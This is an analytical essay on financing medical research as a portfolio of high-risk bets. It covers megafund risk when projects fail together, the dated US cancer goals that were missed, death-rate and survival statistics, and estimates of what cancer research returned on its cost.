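The expected return is 11.9% a year whether the fund backs one project or 150, but the standard deviation falls from 423% with one project to 35% with 150. This lower risk makes borrowing possible. The fund would have a 99.6% chance of at least two successes, which would bring in at least $24.6 billion, so it could promise to repay $24.6 billion after ten years and raise about $16.8 billion immediately. A foundation could guarantee the debt. Fagnan and colleagues put the expected cost of the guarantee at $56.6 million, because the foundation would rarely have to pay.

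Pooling lowers risk, which attracts investors who would otherwise stay away. It doesn't make the research more productive, since each success still costs $4 billion on average. A funder who cares only about expected value, as Karnofsky recommends, gains nothing from the lower risk.

*Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) reports simulations with real drug records in which average approvals per billion dollars rose from 0.57 for single drugs to 1.05 for groups of 20. The increase probably comes from averaging ratios rather than from any benefit of grouping, because the same 20 drugs would cost the same and win the same approvals in one fund or in twenty.

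The megafund example also assumes that every success is worth the same. Suppose instead that one success in 50 is worth 100 times as much as an ordinary one. These rare successes would supply two-thirds of the expected benefit, but a fund with 150 projects would have only a 14% chance of getting even one. The 86% of funds that got none would deliver, on average, a third of the expected benefit. A fund would need about 3,000 projects, costing $600 billion, to have a 95% chance of at least one rare success. An affordable portfolio therefore gives a funder less protection when more of the expected benefit comes from very rare successes.

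Health benefits are also harder to add together than profits. If three of the successful drugs treat the same cancer, doctors will mostly use the best one, and the other two will add little benefit.

### When projects fail together

The 98% figure depends on the projects being independent. Suppose all 150 rest on one theory of how cancer works, and the theory has a 50% chance of being right. Each project has a 10% chance of success if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still 7.5, but the fund is much riskier.

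| How the 150 projects are divided | Chance of no successes | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.05% | 98% |
| Ten separate theories, 15 projects each | 0.6% | 94% |
| Two separate theories, 75 projects each | 25% | 74% |
| One theory | 50% | 50% |

Adding more projects based on the same theory would hardly change the last row, even though the correlation between the outcomes of any two projects in that row is only about 5%, which could easily look harmless. Fagnan and colleagues use a different model, in which shared influences shift the projects' chances more gradually. With a correlation of 10%, their fund would need 600 projects and $120 billion to be as sure of two successes as with 150 independent projects.

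In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah accept that independence between projects "rarely holds in practice". They simulated a fund with 23 early projects for rare diseases. As they raised the correlation between projects from zero to 40%, the shareholders' chance of losing money rose from 11% to 24%, but their chance of earning more than 25% a year also rose, from 7% to 20%. Lo and Siah found no historical estimates of the correlation, so they assumed 20% for their main results.

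Conter and Ion have since supplied some evidence. They counted 47,546 drugs aimed at only 3,464 biological targets, or about 14 drugs per target. A drug was much more likely to be approved if other drugs with the same target had been approved. Developers tested 16 drugs that block one growth-factor receptor, IGF-1R, in 183 trials, and every trial failed.

When Conter and Ion drew 20 drugs at random from the whole database, the chance that none would be approved was below 1%, compared with 79% for a single drug. That is close to the result expected if the drugs succeeded or failed independently, because random draws mix many targets. When they instead picked targets at random and included every drug aimed at each one, the portfolios had a worse balance of risk and return in every year they studied.

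Alzheimer's disease is a more disputed example. Patients have high levels of a protein called amyloid beta in their brains, and many developers bet that removing it would slow the disease. A 2026 review by Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants. According to Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, the review found that the drugs' effects on cognitive decline and dementia severity were absent or trivial, and that they increased the risk of bleeding and swelling in the brain. The reviewers recommend that future research focus on other mechanisms.

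Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the review's design. The review pooled seven antibodies, so the failures could hide a modest benefit from the better ones, and the FDA has fully approved two of the seven, lecanemab and donanemab. Clinical Services Journal's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect, Cochrane review finds* reproduces a response from the Alzheimer's Society, which still considers such drugs worth exploring, though not a "silver bullet". The IGF-1R drugs are therefore the clearer case of projects failing together, but the amyloid drugs still show how much can depend on one theory, even when regulators approve some of the products.

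Theories of Alzheimer's that don't centre on amyloid may do better. Bone (2026), in *Investigational Alzheimer’s drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests*, reports that a drug targeting another protein, tau, slowed the decline of some cognitive functions by more than half in the Phase II CELIA trial. The result still needs to be confirmed in a larger trial, but a funder who had backed only amyloid research would not have supported this drug.

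One advantage of correlation is that a funder can learn about the remaining projects from early results. In the one-theory example, suppose the funder runs 30 projects first and they all fail. The chance that the theory is right drops from 50% to 4%, and the next project's chance of success drops from 5% to 0.4%. Stopping there would save $24 billion. A single early success would instead prove the theory right and double every remaining project's chance to 10%. Something similar happened with cancer drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that help tumours escape the immune system. After the first ones worked, other developers copied them, and at least nine have won FDA approval. The drawback of working in batches is that each batch can take years.

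Most of the evidence on megafunds comes from simulations. *The Health of Nations Fund*, by Cho, Singh and colleagues including Lo (2026), gives the Global Health Investment Fund as a real example. That fund launched in 2013 with $108 million and has supported more than a dozen products, but it is far smaller than a megafund and concentrates on late-stage development. The paper proposes a $12.5 billion fund that would buy candidates at every stage from preclinical research to Phase III, as well as royalties on approved drugs. In the paper's simulations, the fund finances about 25 approved drugs and earns shareholders 12% a year, but part of that return comes from owning safer assets.

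Reports on two companies built on similar ideas reach different conclusions. BridgeBio develops drugs mainly for rare genetic diseases, and Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, say that low correlation between programmes helps make this kind of research cheaper to finance. Kumar is the company's chief executive, so this is not an independent assessment. Centessa combined ten small companies working on unrelated diseases, and the biotechnology blog Owl Posting concludes that "the model did not work". Ten projects are far too few to settle the question, because if each had an independent 5% chance of success, all ten would fail about 60% of the time.

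### Whether "most bets fail" can excuse any record

A funder who expects nine failures in ten can explain away almost any run of bad results. The danger is greater because Open Philanthropy also drops many of the usual checks. Its essay says that a funder looking for big successes shouldn't require strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts, or expect to justify every decision fully in writing. Karnofsky admits that such a funder will often look overconfident and poorly informed, and may be both.

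He proposes several safeguards:

- The funder should compare the best plausible outcome with the worst, and look harder for counterarguments when a project could do serious damage.
- It should employ people who know a field deeply, or find specialists it can trust, and leave most decisions to the best-informed person instead of a committee.
- It should be wary of projects that suit another funder, because that funder may be about to pay for them or may have turned them down for good reasons.
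- It should disclose personal connections and seek the views of people who don't share them.
- It should publish the main arguments for and against a grant, the assumptions that matter most and how it reached the decision.

Karnofsky also distinguishes this approach from arrogance, which he says means being certain you are right and dismissing other people's work. In his view, a good funder admits its doubts, studies the objections and keeps to ordinary standards of honesty.

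These rules are sensible, but they mostly concern how a funder makes decisions, and a funder could follow all of them and still choose badly for decades. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published in December 2016, eight months after the essay, Wildeford proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to get it done.

Counting successes and failures can test a funder's claim about its success rate if the funder says beforehand what a success is and how often it expects one. If it expects one project in ten to succeed and the projects are independent, 30 failures in a row have only a 4% probability, so they would be strong evidence against the claim. If it expects one in 100, it would take about 300 failures to provide equally strong evidence. Thirty failures that all rest on one theory are closer to one failure than to 30 independent ones. The test is also slow in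 medical research because a project can take ten years or more, though trial results give some earlier evidence.

Spreading money across many projects also doesn't correct an error that affects every estimate. If a funder estimates that each of 150 projects has a 5% chance of success and the true figure is 1%, it should expect 1.5 successes instead of 7.5. The case for lowering optimistic estimates towards past success rates therefore applies to a whole portfolio as much as to a single project.

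## What the cancer programme promised and what happened to death rates

Supporters of American cancer research have set several goals with deadlines since 1970, so their hopes can be compared with what happened. The goals came from Congress, the White House, the American Cancer Society (a large charity) and the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that leads federal cancer research.

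### Spending and deaths since 1971

The programme's usual starting point is the National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed in December 1971. The budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) had already grown from $111 million in 1961 to $230 million in 1971, according to McKenzie's report for Congress, *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (1971). Nixon's *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971) gives $337.5 million for the national cancer programme in the next financial year. By 2003, when The Cancer Letter published *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, the NCI was receiving about $4 billion a year, which was 17 times its 1971 budget, or nearly four times after adjusting for consumer price inflation.

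The number of deaths rose too. McKenzie gives an estimate of 335,000 cancer deaths for 1971. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports 619,876 for 2024, and *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports a provisional total of 622,832 for 2025. But these totals are a poor guide to progress, because the population has grown and aged, and cancer mostly kills older people.

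The age-adjusted death rate removes both effects. Statisticians work out the death rate in each age group, then average those rates as if the population always had the same mix of ages. Official figures now use the age mix from 2000.

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Just under 200 |
| 1991 (peak) | 215 |
| 2019 | 146 |
| 2023 | 142 |
| 2024 | 139 |

The US cancer death rate rose for most of the twentieth century because of smoking, and it kept rising for two decades after the National Cancer Act of 1971. It then fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. That is about 1.3% a year. The rate did not drop below its 1971 level until about 2000.

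### A cure by 1976

In September 1970 Congress unanimously passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. Two months later a panel of 26 consultants to the Senate reported that an intensified effort would bring "extraordinary rewards". According to McKenzie's report, the panel wanted $400 million for the first year, rising to $1 billion in 1976, and a new agency modelled on NASA.

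Nixon also compared the task to splitting the atom and travelling to the moon, but he was more careful about dates. In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), he warned that medical research was "notoriously unpredictable" and that the wait might be long. Many scientists were even more cautious. According to Rettig's *Cancer Crusade* (1977), the NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation campaigners were pushing through, and scientists were acutely aware of how slowly and uncertainly research leads to treatments.

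The promise of a cure by 1976, which was not met, came from the programme's most enthusiastic supporters, and it would be unfair to treat it as the expert forecast of the time. The science historian Robert Cook-Deegan later told the Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, that the promise "was not really sincere".

A careful forecaster in 1971 could have predicted that the cancer death rate would keep rising for a while. McKenzie reported that lung cancer deaths among men had increased more than fifteenfold in 40 years, mainly because of cigarettes. Many people who had already smoked for decades would fall ill whatever researchers discovered.

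### Goals for 2000 and 2015

In the 1980s the NCI set a goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000. If the starting point was 1985, mortality had to fall by about 4.5% a year. It fell by less than 0.5% a year. The Cancer Letter reports that the NCI stopped mentioning the goal well before the deadline, after people criticised the institute for making too many promises. The NCI's next two directors set no deadlines for curing cancer.

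Andrew von Eschenbach, who became director in 2002, set a much bolder target. In February 2003 he told the NCI's advisory board that the institute's goal was to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He stressed that he hadn't promised to eliminate cancer itself. He expected some people to avoid the disease, others to have it caught early, and the rest to live with it as a chronic condition.

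The National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015*, which von Eschenbach wrote in August 2003, calls its aim a "challenge goal" and "not a promise". The distinction is reasonable, because someone who sets a goal with a 10% chance of success should expect to miss it, and missing it doesn't show that they misjudged the odds. A funder therefore can't use a challenge goal as an estimate of the chance of success.

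But von Eschenbach also argued that the goal was realistic, calling it "a natural extrapolation of the progress that has been made" (*Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program*, The Cancer Letter, 2003). That is a forecast, though he gave no probability.

He reasoned that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, like the number of transistors on a computer chip. The editors interviewing him objected that the newest cancer drug, Iressa, helped about one in a hundred lung cancer patients. He replied that no single treatment would be enough, and that researchers had already shown that prevention and early detection could work but needed many more methods of each kind.

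The weak step in this argument is the inference from growing knowledge to falling deaths. Knowledge can grow very quickly while the death rate falls slowly, because each further gain may need much more knowledge than the last. Similarly, under Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns, even exponential growth in resources brings only a steady flow of discoveries. The NCI later calculated that the death rate fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015. At that pace, it would have dropped by about 16% between von Eschenbach's announcement and his deadline of 2015, when cancer still killed nearly 600,000 Americans.

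The American Cancer Society set a less extreme goal for the same year. In 1996 its board challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015, which required a fall of about 2.7% a year. The American Cancer Society (2016) reported that the rate had fallen by 26%, or 1.2% a year, though it had to estimate the 2015 figure from the trend over the previous five years. The results varied a lot between cancers.

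| Cancer | Fall in men's death rate, 1990–2015 | Fall in women's death rate, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
| Colorectal | 47% | 44% |
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| All other cancers | 13% | 17% |
| All cancers together | 32% | 22% |

The country met or nearly met the goal for the three most common causes of cancer death in men, but fell far short for the less common cancers. The society described the goal as half achieved. It concluded that the next goal should call for more progress than would happen anyway, but not so much that it stops people from acting.

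The American Cancer Society based its 2035 goals on progress that some Americans had already made. Between 2001 and 2015, the cancer death rate fell by 1.5% a year in the whole population, but by 2.6% a year among people with a college education. Over twenty years, those rates would produce falls of 26% and 41%. This method is much closer to reference-class forecasting than von Eschenbach's was, because a large group of people had already sustained the faster decline for over a decade.

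### The Moonshot

In 2022 President Joe Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a federal effort he had led as vice-president, with the goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. A funder who wants to know whether this will happen can learn more from the past pace of decline than from the four deadlines described so far, all of which the country missed. Four is a small number, and the misses are not independent evidence because the people who set those goals shared much the same optimism.

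According to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden's Cancer Moonshot goal*, the cancer death rate must fall by 2.7% a year to reach the goal. It fell by 2.3% a year from 2016 to 2019, and the study projects a 44% cut by 2047 if that continues. The projection depends heavily on which years the forecaster extrapolates from.

| Annual fall in the death rate | Where the figure comes from | Cut after 25 years | Years needed to halve the rate |
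|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Average from 1991 to 2023 | 28% | 53 |
| 1.5% | Average from 2014 to 2023 | 31% | 46 |
| 2.3% | Average from 2016 to 2019 | 44% | 30 |
| 2.7% | Needed for the Moonshot | 50% | 25 |

The NCI's projection looks optimistic because the death rate fell unusually fast from 2016 to 2019. Between 2019 and 2023, the official rate fell by only about 3% in total, though the pandemic may have distorted those years. It then fell by 1.7% in 2024. The rate was about 142 when Biden set the goal of halving it by 2047. Reaching about 71 by then would now require a fall of about 2.9% every year.

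A big advance in treatment or screening could make cancer death rates fall faster, and the NCI's researchers say a blockbuster drug for a common cancer would help a lot. They also think wider use of existing methods, such as colonoscopy, hormone therapy for breast cancer and help for smokers to quit, might be enough. Still, to meet the Moonshot's goal, the country's cancer death rate would have to fall about twice as fast as it has on average since 1991, for a generation.

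### A verdict of failure just as the decline began

The statistician John Bailar and a colleague, Elaine Smith, made the best-known attack on the programme in 1986. They examined death rates up to 1982 and judged that 35 years of work, mostly on treatment, had been "a qualified failure".

Their critics replied that doctors hadn't yet put recent research into practice and that more results were on the way. Some also objected to the measure, saying that it was meaningless to combine all cancers and that an age-adjusted rate was misleading when the trends for younger and older people differed.

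Eleven years later, Bailar and Gornik (1997) added the data up to 1994 in *Cancer Undefeated* and saw little reason to change the verdict. Their death rates are lower than the official ones above because they used the age mix of 1990. Their rate was 189.6 in 1970, reached 203.0 in 1991 and was 200.9 in 1994. The 1994 rate was 6% higher than when the programme began and 2.7% higher than in 1982.

Bailar and Gornik defended the combined rate, arguing that it stops people from picking out the cancers that suit their argument. Some cancers did show real progress. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved since the 1970s, and Bailar and Gornik credited the better outlook for young patients entirely to treatment. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. The death rate had fallen by about 25% among people under 55 but risen by 15 to 20% among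 older people, who account for most cancer deaths.

The trend in cancer death rates also depended on which year's age mix was used to adjust them. The American population was younger in 1940 than in 1990, so adjusting to the 1940 mix gives more weight to younger people, whose death rates were falling, and makes the trend look better.

Bailar and Gornik's paper came out six years after the death rate peaked, and the rate has kept falling since. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) revisited the question with figures up to 2006, when the rate was 11% below its 1970 level for men and 6% for women. By 2024 the rate for both sexes combined was about 30% below its 1971 level.

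Bailar and Gornik predicted the later fall in death rates, writing that the recent downturn would probably continue and grow, mainly because fewer people were smoking. Their doubts were about treatment. They thought the excitement about drugs based on molecular biology sounded like earlier excitement about chemotherapy and immunology, and they wanted to move money towards prevention. Whether they were too pessimistic depends on how much of the later fall came from treatment, which the overall death rate can't show.

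The timing does show that early death rates can be weak evidence about a programme whose results are slow. In an invented example, a funder starts with a 50% chance that a research programme is effective. Even an effective programme has an 80% chance of showing no fall in deaths after 15 years, because its treatments take so long to arrive. For an ineffective one, the chance is 95%. If deaths haven't fallen after 15 years, the funder should lower the chance that the programme is effective only from 50% to 46%. Suppose that after 35 years the chance of no fall is 20% for an effective programme and 80% for an ineffective one. If deaths still haven't fallen by then, the funder should lower the original 50% to 20%.

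Delays this long are realistic, judging by the Congressional Budget Office's projection that NIH cuts would cost few new drugs in the first decade.

However, "the results are on the way" can excuse any record, just as "most bets fail" can. Bailar and Smith's critics said in 1986 that the results were on the way, and the death rate was no lower eight years later. The claim is testable only if the programme's defenders say beforehand when the results should appear and what should change first.

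In 1990, a committee that the NCI convened at the Senate's request recommended tracking advances in knowledge and early signs of change, such as a drop in smoking, as well as deaths, new cases and survival. This was good advice, because the drop in smoking allowed Bailar and Gornik to foresee a long decline in the death rate when it had fallen by only 1%.

### Why survival can improve without fewer deaths

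People who consider the programme a success often point to survival instead. The five-year relative survival rate was 70% for Americans diagnosed with cancer between 2015 and 2021, up from 49% in the mid-1970s. Relative survival compares cancer patients with other people of the same age, race and sex, so that deaths from other causes don't lower the rate. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) quotes its lead researcher calling the increase a "stunning victory".

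Yet the society's own *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* says that death rates are the best measure of progress, because changes in how doctors detect cancer affect them less. Earlier detection can raise the survival rate in two ways even if it saves nobody.

Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates even if no one lives longer. Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him at 70. If doctors find it at 67, when he has symptoms, he dies three years later and counts as a death within five years. If a screening test finds it at 63, he still dies at 70 but counts as a survivor, because he lives for seven years after the diagnosis.

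Screening finds some cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused trouble. Suppose 1,000 people have dangerous cancers and 510 of them die within five years, so survival is 49%. A new test finds another 700 people with harmless cancers, all of whom survive. There are still 510 deaths, but now among 1,700 patients, so survival rises to 70%.

The second example reproduces the whole American increase without any improvement in treatment. The actual increase did not all come about this way, but part of it probably did. Bailar and Gornik point out that recorded cases of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990, from 65.6 to 131.8 per 100,000, as a new blood test spread. Deaths had not visibly changed, and few experts believed that the disease had really become twice as common.

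National five-year survival rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 63% in the mid-1990s, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026). Over roughly the same period, from 1975 to 1993, the age-adjusted death rate also rose, by about 0.3% a year. A funder could easily have thought the programme was doing very well or failing, depending on which figure they looked at.

Some of the improvement must have been real. The trends may have conflicted because treatment was getting better while smoking and other causes were giving more people cancer. Bailar and Gornik thought it unlikely that these two changes had cancelled out, and considered the point irrelevant because people were still dying at about the same rate. But it is relevant to whether research worked, because a treatment that saves a fifth of patients is valuable even if the number of patients grows by a quarter and deaths stay the same.

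Better survival after a late diagnosis is stronger evidence of progress, because cancers that have spread are rarely harmless. Five-year survival for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%. For melanoma at that stage, it rose from 16% to 35%, and for lung cancer from 2% to 10%. Better scans may account for a little of this. They reveal small secondary tumours that doctors used to miss, so some patients with a better outlook now count as having advanced disease. But overall death rates also fell during these years, which makes real progress much more likely than the survival figures alone would.

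Survival can also understate progress. Someone who gives up smoking and never gets lung cancer reduces the death rate but has no effect on survival, which is measured only among people diagnosed with cancer. A funder that judged prevention and treatment by survival would therefore be biased towards treatment.

### How the threshold decides the verdict

Whether the programme succeeded depends on what counts as success and when someone checks.

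| Definition of success | 25 years after the Act, in 1996 | By 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An end to deaths from cancer | No | No |
| A death rate half its 1971 level | No | No, about 30% lower |
| A death rate a quarter below its 1971 level | No | Yes, since about 2019 |
| A death rate below its 1971 level | No | Yes, since about 2000 |
| A sustained fall from the peak | Just beginning | Yes, since 1991 |

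A funder in 1971 who counted only a cure as success would have left out the progress that followed. The American Cancer Society estimates that the fall in the cancer death rate since 1991 has averted about 4.8 million deaths, through less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. This estimate uses the 1991 peak as its baseline. It would be much lower if measured against the 1971 rate, because the death rate stayed above that level until about 2000.

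The lack of a cure is also only weak evidence against Cotton-Barratt's optimism. Suppose a funder in 1971 had applied his guess for fusion to cancer, giving a cure an even chance by the time total spending reached 100 times its 1971 level. If total spending has since grown twentyfold, the chance of a cure by now would be only about 33% under this model. The lack of one is the more likely result and should lower the funder's confidence only a little. But under the same model, the campaigners would have had little chance of meeting their deadline. Even if total spending had doubled by 1976, the chance of a cure by then would have been about 7.5%.

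## What cancer research contributed and whether it was worth the money

The fall in the American cancer death rate since 1991 doesn't show how much research contributed to it. If most of the fall came from people giving up cigarettes, it is weak evidence about the chance that a search for new treatments will succeed.

### Where the averted deaths came from

Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, used computer models of the American population to separate the causes for five common cancers. For breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, they simulated four versions of history:

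- care stays as it was in 1975 (1990 for prostate cancer)
- only prevention and screening improve
- only treatment improves
- everything improves, as it really did

The researchers credited treatment with the deaths it would have averted on its own, and prevention and screening with the further deaths averted once they were added to the models. For lung cancer, the researchers modelled smoking and treatment separately. For cervical cancer, they assumed that new treatments had made no difference.

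| Cancer | Deaths averted | Share due to prevention and screening | Share due to treatment | Deaths averted by treatment, as a share of all deaths expected without any advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 25% | 75% | 28% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% | 6% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% | 17% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | 100% | Negligible | Negligible |
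| All five | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% | 7% |

The total is higher than the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million, although it covers fewer cancers. The society used the actual 1991 death rate as its baseline, whereas Goddard and colleagues started in 1975 and used a baseline in which people kept smoking as they had before 1964.

Lung cancer dominates the overall result. For the other four cancers together, treatment accounted for about 46% of the averted deaths, a much larger share than for lung cancer, where tobacco is the main cause. The method also slightly favors treatment, because if either a mammogram or a modern drug would have saved a woman from breast cancer, the models count her as saved by the drug.

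The five cancers cause only 42% of American cancer deaths. Goddard and colleagues left out liver, pancreatic and ovarian cancer because the models for them are less developed. They also left out rare cancers, which together cause a quarter of cancer deaths. Nor did they count methods few people had used by 2020, such as lung cancer screening, the newest drugs and the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. Treatment probably did better against some of the missing cancers. For example, it was the main reason death rates from childhood cancers halved. The 80% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to cancer as a whole.

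Prevention and screening came from research too. Researchers had to show that smoking causes lung cancer and that removing polyps from the bowel prevents colorectal cancer. Goddard and colleagues themselves describe the methods they studied as "interventions discovered through research".

This is a good defence of cancer research in general, but a weaker one of the programme that began in 1971, when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. The models measure the benefit of less smoking from 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report on the dangers of smoking, seven years before the Act. Later research may have helped more people to quit, but so did cigarette taxes and limits on advertising.

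Economists have ranked the causes of progress against cancer differently. *Are We Finally Winning the War on Cancer?* (Cutler, 2008) put screening first, changes in behaviour such as less smoking second, and treatment third. *An Economic Evaluation of the War on Cancer* (Sun, Jena and colleagues, 2009) attributed 97% of the value of longer survival to better treatment and almost none to earlier detection. Much of the disagreement arises because Sun and colleagues looked only at people who already had cancer, so a smoker who quit and never fell ill added nothing to their total.

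Progress against other diseases may have hidden some of the progress against cancer. Newswise reports that between 1970 and 2008, death rates fell by 62% for heart disease and 73% for stroke but only 12% for cancer. Samir Soneji, who led the study Newswise describes, argues that people who would once have died of a heart attack now live long enough to get cancer. But the age-adjusted death rate already allows for people living to older ages, so his argument can explain the remaining gap only if the people saved were unusually prone to cancer, perhaps because many of them smoked.

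### What the extra years were worth

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether longer survival was worth what it cost. Their calculation has four main steps.

1. Using cancer registries that cover about 10% of the US population, they estimated that a patient whose cancer began in 2000 could expect to live 3.9 years longer than one whose cancer began in 1988.
2. They used a model of how people trade income against length of life to estimate what a patient would pay for that improvement. The answer was about $322,000, or $82,000 for each extra year.
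3. They subtracted the increase in the lifetime cost of care, $37,000, which left a gain of $285,000 per patient.
4. They repeated this for each year from 1989 to 2000 and multiplied by the number of new patients, 9.5 million in all.

In total, patients gained 23 million extra years of life, worth $1.9 trillion to them after subtracting the extra cost of care. Sun and colleagues compare this with at most $300 billion spent on cancer research and development (R&D) since 1971.

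That upper limit is rough. The NCI received $82 billion over the period, in 2006 dollars discounted to 1988, and Sun and colleagues assumed that this was a quarter of all cancer R&D, which implies a total of about $330 billion. They had reasons to think the true figure was lower, since the federal government's share is probably above a quarter and research from the late 1990s had not yet had time to help anyone.

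Genentech, a company that sells cancer drugs, paid for part of the study and employed one of its authors. Still, the conclusion could hold even if the estimate is much too high. If R&D cost $330 billion, it paid for itself as long as it was responsible for about 17% of the $1.9 trillion. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of prevention and what patients diagnosed after 2000 gained from the same research.

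The 3.9 years is the most doubtful input, because earlier diagnosis can lengthen survival without delaying anyone's death. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then running for US president, said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in America but would have been 44% in England. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* explains that the gap came from American screening, not better care.

Sun and colleagues tested for this bias by assuming that a cancer takes up to three years to move from one stage to the next, then measuring survival from when the disease began. The adjustment hardly changed their results; for 1988 to 1997, the gain in life expectancy was 3.12 years without it and 3.14 years with it.

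The test doesn't account for harmless cancers that only screening would find. Suppose 100 patients each live for five years after diagnosis. Screening then finds 25 more people with harmless cancers, who each live for 20 years after diagnosis. Average survival rises from five years to eight. Multiplying the three-year gain by 125 patients gives 375 extra years of life, although nobody lives longer.

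Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't correct for changes in the kinds of tumour doctors find. They checked whether newly diagnosed patients had become healthier in other ways, but their survey included only about 1,000 such patients, too few to rule that out.

The study's results suggest that the problem may be serious. Life expectancy rose by 3.6 years for breast cancer, 3.5 for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, 1.7 for colorectal cancer, 0.8 for lung cancer and 0.5 for pancreatic cancer. For all cancers together it rose by 3.9 years, more than for any of these five. Either life expectancy rose even more for the remaining cancers, or a growing share of patients had cancers that people survive for a long time. Prostate cancer is the largest of the remaining cancers, and the number of recorded cases rose sharply around 1990 as a new blood test spread.

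Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014) defend survival rates as a measure of progress in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*. They argue that changes in the rate of new cases can hide the link between survival and deaths, and recommend dividing the death rate by the rate of new cases. This helps when cancer really becomes more common, but finding more harmless cancers would also lower the ratio.

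### Linking the gains to drugs and research

Even a real gain in survival may have little to do with new research. The economist Frank Lichtenberg looked for a more direct link between the two in *The Expanding Pharmaceutical Arsenal in the War on Cancer* (2004). He found that survival had improved most for the cancers that gained new drugs fastest, and that new drugs accounted for 50–60% of the improvement in survival over the first six years after diagnosis.

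The NBER's *The Economic Efficiency of Cancer Drugs* describes Lichtenberg's study of 2.1 million people diagnosed with cancer between 1975 and 1995. Lichtenberg found that drugs introduced since 1971 had raised their life expectancy from 9.6 years to 10.6, at a cost of less than $3,000 for each year gained. He adjusted for age, surgery, radiation and the cancer's stage at diagnosis, which reduces the bias from earlier diagnosis but may not remove it.

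The $3,000 is the cost of the drugs patients used. A later study of his put the cost in Canada at $2,730 per year of life, and ITIF's *Pharmaceutical Investment Saves Lives* (2015) criticises that study for leaving out R&D. Newer drugs are also far more expensive. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reports Cutler's finding that some cost $4,000 to $100,000 a year and typically extend life by only a few months.

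A second study, *The Impact of Biomedical Research on U.S. Cancer Mortality* (Lichtenberg, 2018), compared the number of research papers on 47 types of cancer with death rates in the whole population, which avoids the problem with survival. Death rates fell faster for cancers on which the number of papers with research funding had grown faster ten years earlier. A 10% increase in the total number of such papers was associated with a death rate about 3% lower, after allowing for changes in the number of new cases. The number of papers that mentioned no funding made no difference.

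The number of funded papers grew by 11% a year, which implies that they lowered the death rate by 3.5% a year. The death rate fell by 1.5% a year from 1995 to 2009, so without growth in funded research it would have risen by 2% a year, or about a third over the whole period. That is hard to believe, given that Cutler found a rise of only 8% between 1971 and 1990. Lichtenberg warns that the no-growth projection goes far beyond his data.

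The link with papers may not be entirely causal either. Scientists and funders are drawn to cancers where progress looks possible, and death rates for those cancers might have fallen faster than those for other cancers even with less research. Lichtenberg assumes that differences in scientific opportunity do not bias his result. He also could not separate the effect of government funding from that of other funding, because the two grew together.

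*Returns to Society from Investment in Cancer Research and Development* (Chandra, MacEwan and colleagues, 2016) estimated a financial return by relating spending on treatment research to deaths from each type of cancer. An extra $1 million for research on cervical, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer between 1973 and 1990 was associated with more than $5 million in benefits by 2010. Research on ovarian and pancreatic cancer had not repaid its cost. The team expected an extra $1 million spent in 2010 to yield over $28 million in the next 50 years, but this extrapolates from the past. One author worked for Celgene, a cancer drug company.

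In a more cautious British study, *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, Glover, Buxton and colleagues (2014) valued each QALY at £25,000 and subtracted the cost of delivering care. They found a net benefit of £124 billion from 5.9 million QALYs gained between 1991 and 2010, according to *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, a review of such studies. They credited British research with only 17% of this benefit, which is sensible because British patients also benefit from research done abroad. Assuming a 15-year delay between research and benefit, they estimated a return of 10% a year.

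### The cost of a year of life

Benefits greater than the cost show only that cancer research was better than not spending the money. A funder choosing between research and bed nets also needs to know the cost per year of life gained, which depends heavily on which costs the analyst includes.

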